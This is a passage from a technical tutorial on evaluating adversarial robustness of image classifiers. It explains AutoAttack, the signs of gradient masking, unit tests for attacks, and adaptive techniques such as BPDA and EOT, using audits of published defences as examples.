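Here z_y is the logit of the correct class, and z₍₁₎ and z₍₃₎ are the largest and third-largest logits. If the logits are 2, 1 and 0 and the first class is correct, the loss is −(2 − 1)/(2 − 0) = −0.5. It becomes positive once another class overtakes the correct one. If a defence multiplies every logit by 1,000, both parts of the fraction grow equally and the loss is still −0.5, whereas cross-entropy and its gradient would round to zero. Adding a constant to every logit also leaves the loss unchanged, because the formula uses only differences between logits. The denominator uses the third-largest logit because, with the second-largest, the loss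 would be −1 for every correctly classified image and its gradient would be zero.

With Auto-PGD, DLR reduced the average accuracy over the same networks to 48.5%. AutoAttack uses a targeted version that tries the nine highest-scoring wrong classes in turn, which on CIFAR-10 are all the wrong classes. The numerator becomes z_y − z_t for the target t, and the average of the third- and fourth-largest logits replaces z₍₃₎, because otherwise the loss would be constant whenever the target ranked third.

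The boundary attack, FAB, searches for the smallest change that produces an error, like Carlini and Wagner's attack. It treats the decision boundary between the correct class and a target class as locally flat, moves towards the nearest point on it, and repeats the estimate from there. FAB uses the gradients of the logits, not of a loss, which helps against some masked networks.

Square Attack uses no gradient. It changes a randomly placed square of the image, within the budget, and keeps the change if the classifier's scores move towards a misclassification. AutoAttack allows it 5,000 tries per image and gives the three gradient attacks 100 steps per run. An image counts as robust only if it survives all four attacks.

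Against randomised defences, Croce and Hein used EOT, averaging each gradient over 20 random draws. In Square Attack, they evaluated each change by its average effect over 20 passes. They left out FAB because its adversarial examples lie so close to the decision boundary that a slightly different draw can make them fail.

### How far the published figures fell

Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on 49 deterministic networks from recent papers. It gave a lower robust accuracy than the original paper reported for 48 of them. The drop exceeded 10 percentage points for 13 networks and 30 points for eight. For the other network, AutoAttack came within 0.03 points of the published figure, which came from a 200-step attack with 180 restarts. Accuracy was also lower than reported in all nine tests of randomised defences, by more than 10 points in seven.

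Four of the CIFAR-10 networks show why the suite needs different kinds of attack. The level-set defence shapes the surfaces on which the network's output stays constant. The prototype defence gives each class a fixed point in the network's feature space and assigns each image to the class with the nearest point. The budget is 8/255 or 0.031, which are nearly equal.

| Accuracy | Adversarial training (Mądry and colleagues) | Level sets | Class prototypes | k-winners-take-all |
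|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 87.1% | 81.3% | 93.5% | 79.3% |
| Published robust accuracy | 47.0% | 43.2% | 31.4% | 52.4% |
| Auto-PGD, cross-entropy | 44.8% | 79.7% | 89.5% | 40.0% |
| Auto-PGD, targeted DLR | 44.3% | 41.2% | 0.0% | 32.3% |
| FAB | 44.8% | 40.7% | 0.0% | 79.3% |
| Square Attack | 53.1% | 48.0% | 35.8% | 20.4% |
| All four | 44.0% | 40.2% | 0.0% | 18.5% |

On the adversarially trained network, the gradient attacks had nearly the same success rate, and the random search had a lower one. Attacks using cross-entropy almost always failed on the level-set network, but only because its logits were so large that nearly every entry in the gradient was zero. Dividing the logits by a constant made PGD work again. On the k-winners-take-all network, FAB caused no additional misclassifications, while Square Attack did better than any gradient attack.

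Even the combined figure for k-winners-take-all was too high. Square Attack alone, with 10,000 tries and ten restarts, reduced accuracy to 8.0% on a sample of 500 images. Croce and Hein therefore present AutoAttack as the minimum test for a new defence rather than the strongest possible attack.

DLR can also fail. Pintor and colleagues tested a defence that gives nearly equal scores to every class when an image looks unfamiliar. DLR's denominator then becomes tiny and the loss saturates. Auto-PGD reduced the defence's accuracy to 20% with DLR, but to 2% with cross-entropy.

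### Four results that should not happen

Athalye and colleagues list four signs of masked gradients. In each, an attack with more power achieves less than one with less.

One sign of masked gradients is that a single-step attack such as FGSM beats an iterative one such as PGD. PGD has the same information and perturbation budget as FGSM and can adjust its direction after each step, so it should find at least as many adversarial examples. If it finds fewer, it has probably got stuck at a poor local optimum. A programming error can produce the same result, for instance if the code returns PGD's last image when an earlier one had already fooled the classifier.

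Another sign of masked gradients is that a black-box attack succeeds more often than a white-box one. A white-box attacker can do everything a black-box attacker can and also knows the weights, so the white-box attack should do at least as well unless the gradients are misleading. RobustBench automatically flags an evaluation when Square Attack gives a lower accuracy than AutoAttack's gradient attacks.

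The size of the gap between Square Attack and the gradient attacks matters. Square Attack was the best attack, or tied for best, on all nine MNIST networks that Croce and Hein tested, including one whose designers had proved that its robust accuracy was at least 93.32%. That network's accuracy was 93.97% under Square Attack and 94.88% under the best gradient attack. The gradient attack had missed some adversarial examples, but given the proven bound, it overstated robustness by at most about 1.6 points. If the gap had been 30 points, the overstatement would have been at least that large.

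The third contradiction is accuracy above 0% when the perturbation has no size limit. An attacker who can change every pixel freely can replace a cat with a photograph of a truck, so an attack that fails is missing adversarial examples that exist. Pintor and colleagues ran this check with Auto-PGD on six published robust networks, using ten images for each. The attack failed on two to five images for five of the networks, and on all ten for the sixth. They call these evaluations unreliable, but they did not repair the attacks and rerun them at 8/255, so the result does not show whether the published figures are too high, or by how much.

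Finally, random sampling may find adversarial examples where a gradient attack finds none. Athalye and colleagues suggest sampling at least 100,000 points within the budget. Random sampling is a very weak attack because random changes mostly cancel out, as in the linear example at the start. If it succeeds on an image that PGD could not break, adversarial examples must be fairly common around that image, and the gradient must be pointing PGD away from them.

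Every masked defence that Athalye and colleagues knew of showed at least one of these signs, but they warn that the list may not cover every case.

### Curves and slices

Two plots make the contradictions easy to spot. The first shows accuracy against the budget, and should start at clean accuracy and fall steadily to zero. At a budget of 128/255, an attack can turn every image into the same grey square, so accuracy on CIFAR-10's ten equally common classes cannot exceed 10%. If the curve levels off above that, the attack has failed.

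The second plot shows accuracy, or the average loss, against the number of steps. Accuracy should fall and then level off. If it is still falling at the last step, the attack needs more steps. But a flat curve does not show that the attack has reached the highest loss it could. Croce and Hein found that PGD with a fixed step size usually levels off after a few steps at a lower loss than Auto-PGD reaches, and that running it for 1,000 steps does not help. The evaluator should therefore vary the step size as well.

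A loss-surface slice shows why an attack is failing. The evaluator picks two directions in image space, v₁ and v₂, and plots the loss at x + a·v₁ + b·v₂ over a grid of a and b. Pintor and colleagues take v₁ as the direction from the attack's starting image to its final one. A gradient attack needs a smooth slope. A flat surface suggests saturation, a rugged one suggests noise or discontinuities, and one that changes each time it is plotted reveals randomness in the defence. On CIFAR-10, the slice covers only two directions in a 3,072-dimensional space, so the rest of the surface may be rough even if the slice is smooth.

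### Six automatic indicators

Reading plots takes judgement, and Pintor and colleagues wanted checks that software could run. They propose six indicators, each tied to one way a gradient attack can fail.

| Indicator | Triggers when | Suggested repair |
|---|---|---|
| Unavailable gradients | The gradient is zero, or computing it produces an error | Use a differentiable stand-in (BPDA) |
| Unstable predictions | The loss changes by 10% or more on average over 100 random points within an l2 distance of 0.001 | Average over many draws (EOT) |
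| Silent success | The attack found an adversarial example but returned a later image that fails | Keep the best image |
| Incomplete optimisation | The last ten steps account for 1% or more of the total progress in the loss | Take more or larger steps |
| Transfer failure | The image fools the simplified model used for the gradient, but not the real defence | Attack the whole defence |
| Unconstrained attack failure | The attack fails even without a budget | Change the loss |

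The first two checks need only ten images and come before the attack, because a zero or random gradient makes the rest of the run pointless. The next three use records of the attack, and the unconstrained attack comes last, if the defence still seems robust.

Pintor and colleagues found the silent success bug in the PGD code of the four most widely used attack libraries. In the original evaluation of k-winners-take-all, it affected 23% of the images they tested.

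They then reran several flawed evaluations on 100 images each. One ensemble's designers had used only ten steps of PGD, and the incomplete-optimisation indicator triggered on every image. With 100 steps, accuracy fell from 48% to 0%. Defensive distillation triggered the indicators for unavailable gradients and unconstrained failure, and attacking its logits reduced accuracy from 95% to 1%. An ordinary network and an adversarially trained one, both with sound evaluations, triggered none of the indicators.

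For k-winners-take-all, the repairs reduced accuracy from 67% to 9%, but two indicators still triggered. They correctly showed that the attack could be stronger, since Tramèr and colleagues reduced accuracy to almost zero with an attack that averaged over ten times as many copies of each image.

### Planting an adversarial example

All these checks look for symptoms. Zimmermann, Brendel and colleagues (2022), in *Increasing Confidence in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations*, test the attack directly by giving it a problem that certainly has a solution. They compare this to a unit test in software, which runs one piece of code on a case with a known answer. For each test image x, the procedure is:

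1. Draw many random images well inside the budget around x, and one or more images exactly at its edge.
2. Pass them all through the defended network, up to but not including its last layer.
3. Train a new last layer with two classes, "inside" and "edge", until it separates the two groups perfectly. Skip the image if this proves impossible. Scale the new logits to the range of the old ones, so that any saturation carries over.
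4. Start from x and run the original attack on the rebuilt classifier.

The image x is in the "inside" class, and every edge image is an adversarial example within the budget. An attack that cannot find one is too weak to support a claim about the original defence, which shares all the other layers. Zimmermann and colleagues require the attack to succeed on at least 95% of images.

The test also needs the right difficulty. If the "edge" region is large, even random search can find it, so the evaluator gives random search about the same number of tries and checks that it does much worse than the attack. Zimmermann and colleagues recommend starting with the hardest version and easing it until the attack succeeds almost every time. The attack passes only if it reaches that rate on a version where random search still fails. In their example, a defence kept 32.3% accuracy under its original PGD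 attack, 8.2% under Auto-PGD and 0.7% under FAB. As they made the test harder, the two weaker attacks succeeded less often, while FAB still succeeded every time.

The original attacks failed the test for 11 of 13 published defences. Stronger attacks had already broken nine of the 11, and Zimmermann and colleagues used the test to find serious faults in the evaluations of the other two. In one, the attack found the planted example only 4% of the time. The code left the network's normalisation layers updating during the attack, so the network kept changing. Freezing those layers and raising the number of PGD steps from 20 to 75 produced a perfect test score, and the defence's accuracy fell from 60.15% to 1% or less.

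The other defence used a detector, so the test needs two versions. In the regular version, the planted example must evade the detector. In the inverted version, it must trigger the detector, which an attack that ignores the detector cannot aim to do. The original attack scored 26% and 63% on the two versions. An attack aimed at both the classifier and the detector scored 99% and lowered accuracy from 99% to below 12%.

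Two flawed evaluations passed the test. In one, the attack pushed images away from the classifier's predicted label rather than the true one, so it sometimes corrected the classifier's mistakes. The rebuilt classifier makes no mistakes on unperturbed images, so this flaw had no effect in the test. In the other, random search succeeded more than 75% of the time, which made the test too easy to be informative.

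Conversely, four attacks that broke a defence still failed the unit test, probably because even stronger attacks exist. An adversarial example is valid even if a poor attack found it, so the test matters only for claims that a defence held.

The basic procedure assumes an ordinary linear last layer. Zimmermann and colleagues had to train a matching set of new last layers for an ensemble in their sample. The test may be impossible to run on defences that classify by other means, such as a generative model's likelihoods.

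### Reading a table of results

In this invented example, a paper claims 65% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 at an l-infinity budget of 8/255, and an evaluator obtains these results on 1,000 test images.

| Line | Attack (invented results) | Budget | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | None | 0 | 88% |
| 2 | FGSM | 8/255 | 58% |
| 3 | PGD, 10 steps | 8/255 | 66% |
| 4 | PGD, 100 steps | 8/255 | 65% |
| 5 | PGD, 100 steps | 128/255 | 47% |
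| 6 | Auto-PGD, cross-entropy | 8/255 | 64% |
| 7 | Auto-PGD, targeted DLR | 8/255 | 39% |
| 8 | Square Attack | 8/255 | 31% |
| 9 | 100,000 random points per image | 8/255 | 79% |
| 10 | Every attack at 8/255, worst case for each image | 8/255 | 24% |

Line 1 is unremarkable. Line 2 is inconsistent with lines 3 and 4, because one step does more damage than 100. A paper that reported only lines 3 and 4 would seem convincing, because the attack would appear to work and to have converged. A working attack could not produce line 5, since turning every image into a grey square would reduce accuracy to 10%.

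Line 6 shows that a better step size does not help. The drop of 25 points on line 7, where only the loss and the choice of targets have changed, suggests that the outputs are saturated. But saturation cannot fully explain the results, because it does not affect DLR and Square Attack still does better on line 8. The defence may also have a jagged loss surface or use randomness. The evaluator can check for jaggedness by plotting a slice of the loss surface, and for randomness by classifying the same image several times.

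Line 9 needs a closer look than the others. Random points fooled the classifier on 90 images that it had classified correctly, which is a bad sign for the defence but doesn't necessarily mean that the gradient is masked. The evaluator should check whether PGD also fooled the classifier on those 90 images. If PGD failed on 40 of them in line 4, the gradient is masked around those 40.

The paper's 65% is now at most 24%, and this figure is also provisional. There are so many signs of masking that the evaluator should repair the gradient and attack again before quoting any number.

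Even if every line had been in order, all the attacks could have missed the same adversarial examples. The checks would show no contradiction, because they compare attacks only with one another or with a case whose answer the evaluator knows. Pintor and colleagues make this point about their indicators, which detect known failures just as software tests detect known bugs. Zimmermann and colleagues describe their test as a necessary condition. Passing the checks makes a robustness figure worth taking seriously, but only a certificate can rule out a better attack. The checks also do not cover any norm or budget outside the original claim.

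### How papers reported these checks in 2026

Papers on new defences now often include a section on masked gradients, but the tests in it can be the ones that are easy to pass. In *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Activation Amplification and Attenuation*, Gonçalves, Huang and colleagues (2026) add a small module that rescales a network's internal signals. They report that accuracy falls as PGD takes more steps and as the budget grows, and that Square Attack is weaker than the gradient attacks. They conclude that the module does not rely on masking. However, their budgets stop at 64/255, and they report neither random sampling nor a unit test.

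Their other results give more reason for doubt. These are the figures for one adversarially trained network, a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 at 8/255:

| Version | PGD, 100 steps | Carlini-Wagner, 30 steps | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without the module | 47.5% | 48.2% | 44.3% |
| Trained with the module, then switched off | 48.9% | 51.6% | 46.7% |
| Trained with the module, left on | 57.0% | 52.3% | 47.3% |

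Under AutoAttack the complete method gains 3.0 points, of which 2.4 remain when the module is off. Switching the module on adds 8.1 points under PGD but only 0.6 under AutoAttack. So at test time the module appears mainly to make PGD less effective. The complete method's gain under AutoAttack may well be real, but it is about a third of its gain under PGD, and none of the three checks could reveal the difference.

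Durgule examines whether the path that PGD takes reveals more than the final accuracy, by comparing the network trained at a budget of 0.1 with the one trained at 0.2. Under attacks at 0.1, the two networks' average losses rise in much the same way, and their accuracies are also close (73% and 75%). Durgule contrasts the similar losses with a 60-point difference in robust accuracy, but that difference appears only under attacks at 0.2, which weakens the comparison.

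At the start of the attack, successive gradients had an average cosine similarity of 0.76 in the network trained with a budget of 0.1. The average was 0.20 in the network trained with a budget of 0.2, which scored far better at the larger budget. Durgule infers that a robust network need not have steady gradients. But masking can also produce unsteady gradients, and the study tested robustness only with PGD. Running Square Attack on the second network would help decide between the two explanations.

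Some tools now screen for gradient masking before the main attacks begin. *AUTO-ART* (Talluri, 2026) describes a package of more than 50 attacks that first measures how close a gradient attack has come to converging. This measure can catch an attack that stopped too early, but it can also miss masking in a saturated network, because a zero gradient looks like perfect convergence. Talluri reports that the screen was right in 92% of the cases it flagged, but this figure doesn't measure how many masked networks it missed.

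A warning sign can have a cause other than masked gradients, but researchers then have to argue for it. *Fluently Lying* (Kang and Baek, 2026) describes attacks on an object detector built from a spiking network, whose units communicate in all-or-nothing pulses. Ten steps of PGD lowered the detector's score on a standard accuracy measure from 0.528 to 0.042. The stronger Auto-PGD lowered it only to 0.056, even with 100 steps. Kang and Baek acknowledge that this resembles obfuscated gradients but reject that explanation, partly because transfer attacks had little effect.

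That argument depends on how strong the transfer attacks are. Jiang and Chen (2026), in *The Scissors Effect*, found that randomly resizing the image at each step, a common default setting, lowered the success of attacks built on an adversarially trained ImageNet model by 10.3 points. Kang and Baek's detection counts are better evidence. Their attack was designed to lower the detector's confidence, not its accuracy, and the stronger version removed 89% of detections, compared with 29% for the weaker one. The optimiser was therefore making progress on its objective, but that objective did not match the measure of damage. An attack whose loss targets accuracy would test this explanation.

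## Adapting the attack so that the gradient is useful again

Once the checks suggest that the gradient is masked, the evaluator has to find which part of the defence causes this and adapt the attack to that part. The usual changes are to substitute another derivative for the one that fails, average the gradient over random draws, optimise over different variables, compute the loss on the logits, or attack a simplified copy of the defence. Attackers often combine several of these.

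### Substituting a derivative: BPDA

Many defences process the image with a function g and pass the result to an ordinary classifier f. By the chain rule, the gradient of the loss is the derivative of g multiplied by the gradient of f's loss at the processed image. If g rounds pixel values, its derivative is zero almost everywhere, so the gradient of the loss is too.

Athalye and colleagues introduced backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA) for this situation. The attacker runs the real g forwards but uses the derivative of a smooth stand-in when computing the gradient. A defence that cleans images has to keep them recognisable, so g(x) ≈ x, and the simplest stand-in is the identity function, whose derivative is 1. This gives

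∇ₓL(f(g(x)), y) ≈ ∇ᵤL(f(u), y), taken at u = g(x)

In words, the attacker computes the classifier's gradient at the processed image and applies it to the unprocessed one.

Take an image of two pixels and a defence that rounds each to one decimal place. From the rounded values u₁ and u₂, the classifier computes the score s = u₁² − u₂ + 0.03, and it answers "cat" if s is positive and "dog" if it is negative. The original pixels are 0.565 and 0.335, and the attacker may move each by 0.03. A tiny change to either pixel leaves the rounded values at 0.6 and 0.3, so the true derivative is zero and PGD has nothing to follow. But the classifier's own gradient at (0.6, 0.3) is (2 × 0.6, −1) = (1.2, −1). To lower the score, the attacker should darken the first pixel and brighten the second. With steps of 0.01, this happens:

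| Step | Pixels | Rounded pixels | Score with rounding | Score without rounding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.565, 0.335 | 0.6, 0.3 | 0.09 | 0.014 |
| 1 | 0.555, 0.345 | 0.6, 0.3 | 0.09 | −0.007 |
| 2 | 0.545, 0.355 | 0.5, 0.4 | −0.12 | −0.028 |

The first step has no visible effect, but the second takes both pixels across a rounding boundary, and the answer changes to "dog".

The last column shows why the attacker should use the stand-in only in the backward pass. If the attacker also dropped the rounding from the forward pass, the score would be negative after one step and the attack would stop, even though the real defence still labels the image "cat". The forward pass has to run the real defence because it supplies the true loss and the point at which to take the gradient. When Athalye and colleagues used the stand-in in both passes, the attack became many times less effective against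 one defence and completely ineffective against another.

### When the stand-in is a poor match

BPDA deliberately uses a wrong gradient, and it works only if that gradient agrees well enough with a useful direction over many steps. A more elaborate stand-in can be worse than the identity. BaRT, short for Barrage of Random Transforms, puts each image through a random series of changes such as cropping, blurring and JPEG compression. Its designers trained small neural networks to imitate the transformations and used them as stand-ins. Sitawarin, Golan-Strieb and Wagner (2022), in *Demystifying the Adversarial Robustness of Random Transformation Defenses*, rebuilt BaRT on Imagenette, a ten-class subset of ImageNet, and compared several ways of getting the gradient at a budget of 16/255:

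| Source of the gradient | Accuracy, full BaRT | Accuracy, differentiable transformations only |
|---|---|---|
| No attack | 88.1% | 87.4% |
| Mostly imitating networks | 52.3% | 65.3% |
| Identity | 36.5% | 41.3% |
| Exact derivative, imitating networks where there is none | 25.2% | – |
| Exact derivative throughout | – | 26.1% |

The networks used to imitate BaRT's transformations computed each output pixel only from input pixels fewer than 11 places away, so they could not imitate a crop, which moves pixels much further. BaRT also chains several transformations, and one bad imitation can spoil the gradient for the whole chain.

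The attacker should therefore use exact derivatives wherever they exist. *Evaluating the Adversarial Robustness of Adaptive Test-time Defenses* (Croce, Gowal and colleagues, 2022) re-tests a purifier whose designers had attacked it with BPDA, although every operation was differentiable. The designers reported 69.7% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, but an attack with exact gradients reduced this to 33.7%. That attack also averaged each gradient over 200 random draws, so BPDA's approximate gradients may not account for the whole difference.

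BPDA also fails on a quantity that has no close smooth approximation. For example, one detector counts how many attack steps it takes to change an image's label, and its designers applied BPDA to loss terms meant to control that count. Tramèr and colleagues conclude that BPDA works only if the function is already "almost differentiable".

### Averaging over the defence's randomness: EOT

A randomised defence classifies t(x), where t is a transformation drawn afresh each time. The attacker wants an image that fails under most draws, and so maximises the average loss. Expectation over transformation (EOT) relies on the fact that the gradient of an average is the average of the gradients:

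∇ₓ E[L(f(t(x)), y)] = E[∇ₓL(f(t(x)), y)] ≈ (1/n) · Σᵢ ∇ₓL(f(tᵢ(x)), y)

The attacker draws n new transformations at every step. If t includes a step such as rounding, BPDA supplies the derivative for that part.

An attack on a randomised defence has to average over the randomness within each step. Mixup Inference blends the input with randomly chosen other images before classifying it. Its designers ran PGD several times, averaged the finished perturbations, and reported about 57% accuracy on CIFAR-10. But averaging perturbations that each fail usually produces another that fails. Tramèr and colleagues instead computed the gradient through the whole blending procedure, with new images at each step, and accuracy fell to 43.9%. The underlying network had 42.5% accuracy under attack without the defence, so the blending added almost no robustness.

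Too few draws also make a defence look stronger than it is. *DRIFT* (2025) reports tests of a randomised defence with 5, 10 and 20 draws per step. At 8/255, accuracy fell by about 19 points between 5 and 20 draws, and 6.3 of those points were lost between 10 and 20, so accuracy was still falling after 10 draws. *TARO* (2026), which proposes a purifier, combines BPDA with 15 draws. No fixed number is safe for every defence, so the evaluator should increase the number of draws until accuracy stops falling.

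The strength of the attack also depends on what the attacker averages. Sitawarin and colleagues tuned their own random-transformation defence to be as robust as possible. Ordinary EOT, which averages the cross-entropy losses, left 70.8% accuracy on Imagenette. They then averaged the logits over the draws and used a loss that pushes the highest wrong logit above the correct one. The gradient of this loss varied less from draw to draw. Combined with a reweighting of the gradient inside the network and an optimiser that keeps momentum from earlier steps, it cut accuracy to 6.3%. The new loss and the reweighting without momentum left 51%, while the optimiser without them left 23%, so much of the drop came from the optimiser. The improvement over ordinary EOT was far smaller on CIFAR-10, where accuracy fell from 33.8% to 29.9%.

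AutoAttack with ten draws left the same Imagenette defence with 85.5% accuracy, more than plain EOT did. Its attacks usually stop at the first misclassification. That is sensible against a deterministic classifier, but a random one may misclassify an image on one draw and label it correctly on the next.

### Changing variables to avoid a loop

Some defences run an optimisation loop on each image, for instance to find the closest picture that a generative model can produce. Differentiating through all the iterations can make the gradient vanish or explode. Athalye and colleagues look for a smooth function h whose outputs the loop leaves alone, so that g(h(z)) = h(z), and then search over z instead of over the pixels:

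minimise ‖h(z) − x‖² + c · ℓ(h(z))

The first term keeps the new image close to the original, and ℓ is small when the classifier mislabels the new image. The loop would return h(z) unchanged, so the attacker differentiates only through h and the classifier. If the loop searches for the nearest image that a generator can produce, h can be that generator.

This fails if the real loop does not work as intended. Athalye and colleagues found adversarial examples among the outputs of Defense-GAN's generator, but the defence's imperfect search moved those images elsewhere, so they had to use BPDA instead. The method can also fail if h cannot reproduce the fine detail of the original image, because h(z) may then lie outside the perturbation budget for every z.

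Another way round a loop is to use its intermediate images. One purifier adjusts the image in five gradient steps, tries this at eleven different strengths and keeps the best result. If x₁, …, x_T are the images it passes through, the attacker can follow

(1/T) · Σₜ ∇L(f(xₜ), y)

which pushes all of them towards an error. The identity stand-in would use only the final image. The purifier's designers had reported 51.0% accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, and Croce and colleagues reduced it to 3.7% with 1,000 iterations of this attack.

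### Losses on logits and features

Carlini and Wagner's loss on logits repaired the attack on defensive distillation, but a defence can have awkward logits too. In the class-prototype network that AutoAttack reduced to 0.0%, Tramèr and colleagues found that the largest logit was usually near 0 and the others near −200. Dividing the logits by a constant, as for distillation, lowered accuracy only from 24% to 18%. They then discarded the softmax and minimised the distance that the classifier actually compares:

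‖φ(x′) − μ_t‖²

Here φ(x′) is the image's feature vector and μ_t is the prototype of a wrong class t. Trying each wrong class in turn brought accuracy below 0.5%.

A similar loss defeats some detectors. One rejects an image if its logits change too much when the detector adds random noise. PGD tends to produce images that the classifier labels with unusually high confidence, and attacks that minimise the change produce images very close to the decision boundary. The detector catches both, and its designers reported a 71.4% detection rate. Tramèr and colleagues picked an ordinary image x_t from another class and minimised ‖z(x′) − z(x_t)‖², which makes the altered image's logits resemble those of an ordinary one. The detector then caught 10% to 17% of the images, depending on its settings, and none once the attack averaged this loss over the noise. The designers had also tried EOT, but with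 the usual PGD loss, which still produced images with unusually high confidence. Matching logits is harder on an adversarially trained network, so this attack would probably work less well there.

### Attacking a simplified copy

If a defence adds components to a trained network, the attacker can leave out the troublesome ones. With f̃ as the simplified copy, the attack finds

δ* = the δ within the budget that maximises L(f̃(x + δ), y)

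and tests x + δ* on the full defence. This is a transfer attack, but the copy can be much closer to its target than an independently trained network would be.

Attacking the network without its extra components works best when those components barely change the decision boundary. One defence adjusts every image to raise the classifier's confidence in the label it already predicts, which flattens the loss but should not change any label. Its designers reported 79.2% accuracy under attack. Croce and colleagues made adversarial images on the bare network, and these reduced accuracy to 63.7% both with and without the defence. An attack that used only the predicted labels also did equally well in both cases, reducing accuracy to 66.6%.

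The copy can run the same defence for fewer steps. Croce and colleagues attacked a 20-step purification loop through a five-step version and reduced accuracy to 61.0%, below the 63.0% of the network without the loop. But a copy can be too simple. In *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026), the copy of a diffusion purifier, which removes noise from the image in stages, worked poorly with one denoising step. Three steps gave most of the benefit, and five took much more time for little further gain.

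By default, AutoAttack returns the original image when it finds no adversarial example, so an evaluator who transfers its output from an already robust network is mostly testing the defence on clean images. On one defence built on such a network, transferred AutoAttack images left 60.9% accuracy, which made it look more robust than the underlying network, at 53.9%. Croce and colleagues instead used Auto-PGD and kept the highest-loss image even when it had not fooled the network used to generate it, which reduced the defence's accuracy to 52.2%.

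### Nine defences from one conference

Athalye and colleagues developed BPDA and the change of variables while auditing defences accepted at the machine-learning conference ICLR 2018. They examined all nine that claimed white-box robustness without proof, and found that seven relied on obfuscated gradients. Their attacks defeated six of those completely and the seventh, Defense-GAN, partly. The other two defences were forms of adversarial training, and the auditors could not reduce the accuracy under attack of either below what its designers had reported.

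Thermometer encoding replaces each pixel value with a row of zeros and ones. With ten levels, the value 0.66 becomes 1111110000, because it exceeds 0.1, 0.2 and so on up to 0.6. The aim was to stop the network behaving linearly, but the jumps also remove the gradient. The designers built a special attack on the encoded values and found about 50% accuracy on CIFAR-10 at a budget of 0.031. For BPDA, Athalye and colleagues replaced the k-th entry of an l-level code, in the backward pass only, with

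min(max(x − k/l, 0), 1)

This ramp has slope 1 wherever the pixel exceeds the level and slope 0 elsewhere, so for a pixel value of 0.66 the attacker adds up the classifier's gradients for the first six entries. Accuracy fell to 1% at a budget of 0.015 and to 0% at 0.031.

The designers had also trained a version on their own attack and reported 80% accuracy. Their results already included a warning sign, since examples transferred from another network had reduced accuracy to 67%. BPDA reduced it to 30%, well below the level that adversarial training reaches without thermometer encoding. As with k-winners-take-all, the network had been trained against an attack too weak to prepare it for stronger ones.

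Another paper proposed five input transformations for ImageNet. The strongest kept over 60% accuracy in the designers' tests. The repair depended on the transformation:

- For random cropping and rescaling, EOT was enough.
- For JPEG compression and for storing pixels with fewer levels, the attack used BPDA with the identity.
- Total variance minimisation drops random pixels and fills them in smoothly, and quilting rebuilds the image from patches of clean pictures. Both are random and non-differentiable, so the attack combined EOT with BPDA.

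The strongest defence fell to 0% accuracy at the smallest perturbation its designers had considered, and it gave every image the wrong label the attacker had chosen for it.

One defence scales a 299 × 299 image to a random size of up to 330 pixels a side, then places it at random on a black 331 × 331 square. Its designers attacked a small fixed set of these combinations of size and position, and reported 32.8% accuracy. They called an attack over many more combinations "computationally impossible". There are about 12,500, but EOT needs only a sample of them at each step. EOT reduced accuracy to 0.0% with a perturbation size of 0.031, even though Athalye and colleagues counted an attack as successful only if the image was misclassified ten times out of ten.

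Stochastic activation pruning (SAP) randomly switches off units inside a trained network. It is more likely to keep units with large values, and it scales up the ones it keeps to compensate. Athalye and colleagues averaged gradients over its random draws and reported 0% accuracy on CIFAR-10 with perturbations of up to 0.031. *Erratum Concerning the Obfuscated Gradients Attack on Stochastic Activation Pruning* (Dhillon and Carlini, 2020) explains that this result was wrong because Carlini's re-implementation did not average SAP's output over many passes. The corrected version uses 100. Leaving out the averaging had lowered clean accuracy, and Carlini had restored it by sampling twice as many units, which weakened the defence.

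Against the correct version of SAP, the 2018 attack's targeted success rate stayed below 50% even after 10,000 steps. Examples made on the network without SAP succeeded 70% of the time, which is a classic sign of masking. Dhillon, who had designed SAP, and Carlini therefore kept the pruning in the forward pass but computed the gradient through the undefended network, and accuracy fell to 0.1%. The audit's conclusion about SAP was right, but for two years the published evidence did not support it. Dhillon and Carlini could trace the error only because the code for both papers was public. They also warn that BPDA often makes an attack worse unless the attacker applies it very carefully.

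The remaining two of the six were PixelDefend, which BPDA broke, and a detector based on distances between neighbouring images. Breaking the detector required no new gradient technique, because high-confidence adversarial examples made without knowledge of it already passed as normal.

### Thirteen defences that had faced adaptive attacks

Tramèr and colleagues chose thirteen defences to illustrate different ideas, and reported on all of them. They read each paper and its code for reasons the original attack might have failed, tested those guesses, and then alternated between improving the loss and improving the search.

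The main advice from Tramèr and colleagues is to keep the attack simple, because a simple attack is easier to debug. The detector that counts attack steps also checks whether the prediction survives random noise. Its designers had attacked it with a sum of four loss terms, which made it hard to tell which term was failing. Tramèr and colleagues instead used PGD to make a high-confidence adversarial example, then did a binary search along the straight line back to the original image until they found a point that passed both checks. This attack reduced CIFAR-10 accuracy to 0%, and the detector caught none of the adversarial examples.

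They also attack the whole defence whenever they can. One defence compressed images with a method related to the Fourier transform, and its designers had tested it only on adversarial examples made for the classifier behind it. The compression was fully differentiable, so an ordinary attack could target the compression and the classifier together. That attack needed to change a median of 14.8 pixels, about the same as for an undefended network.

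One part of a complicated defence often decides the outcome. For example, a generative classifier added up four scores for each class, but Tramèr and colleagues found that only one of them varied much between classes. PGD on that score alone, with extra random draws, reduced accuracy to below 5% on both MNIST and CIFAR-10.

A higher loss must also always mean a better attack. Another defence trained one detector per class and returned the class whose detector scored highest, but rejected the input if that score was too low. The designers' attack maximised the highest score among the wrong classes. Suppose the correct detector scores 5 and the best wrong one scores 3. Raising both by 2 raises the loss from 3 to 5, but the classification stays correct. Tramèr and colleagues chose a target class, raised its score relative to the highest of the others until it was the highest, and only then raised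 it further to avoid rejection. Repeating this for every wrong class lowered robust accuracy from 55% to 37%.

Sometimes an attack has a suitable loss function but fails because its search is poor. Longer runs and a different kind of attack were enough to break the ADP ensemble, while breaking k-winners-take-all required averaging gradients over a wider region.

ME-Net, which deletes random pixels and reconstructs the image, weakened adversarial training, as thermometer encoding did. Its adversarially trained version had 50% accuracy under BPDA, but averaging the gradient over 40 random deletions at each attack step reduced this to 32%. The same kind of network reaches over 40% with adversarial training alone.

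These themes are not strict rules. An attack on the members' average probabilities defeated EMPIR, an ensemble that takes a majority vote, even though the average does not match the vote exactly. "Circumvented" also does not always mean that accuracy under attack fell to 0%. Tramèr and colleagues set out to show that the published figures were too high, and some defences kept the robustness of an underlying network that was already robust. The designers of twelve of the thirteen defences replied and confirmed the results.

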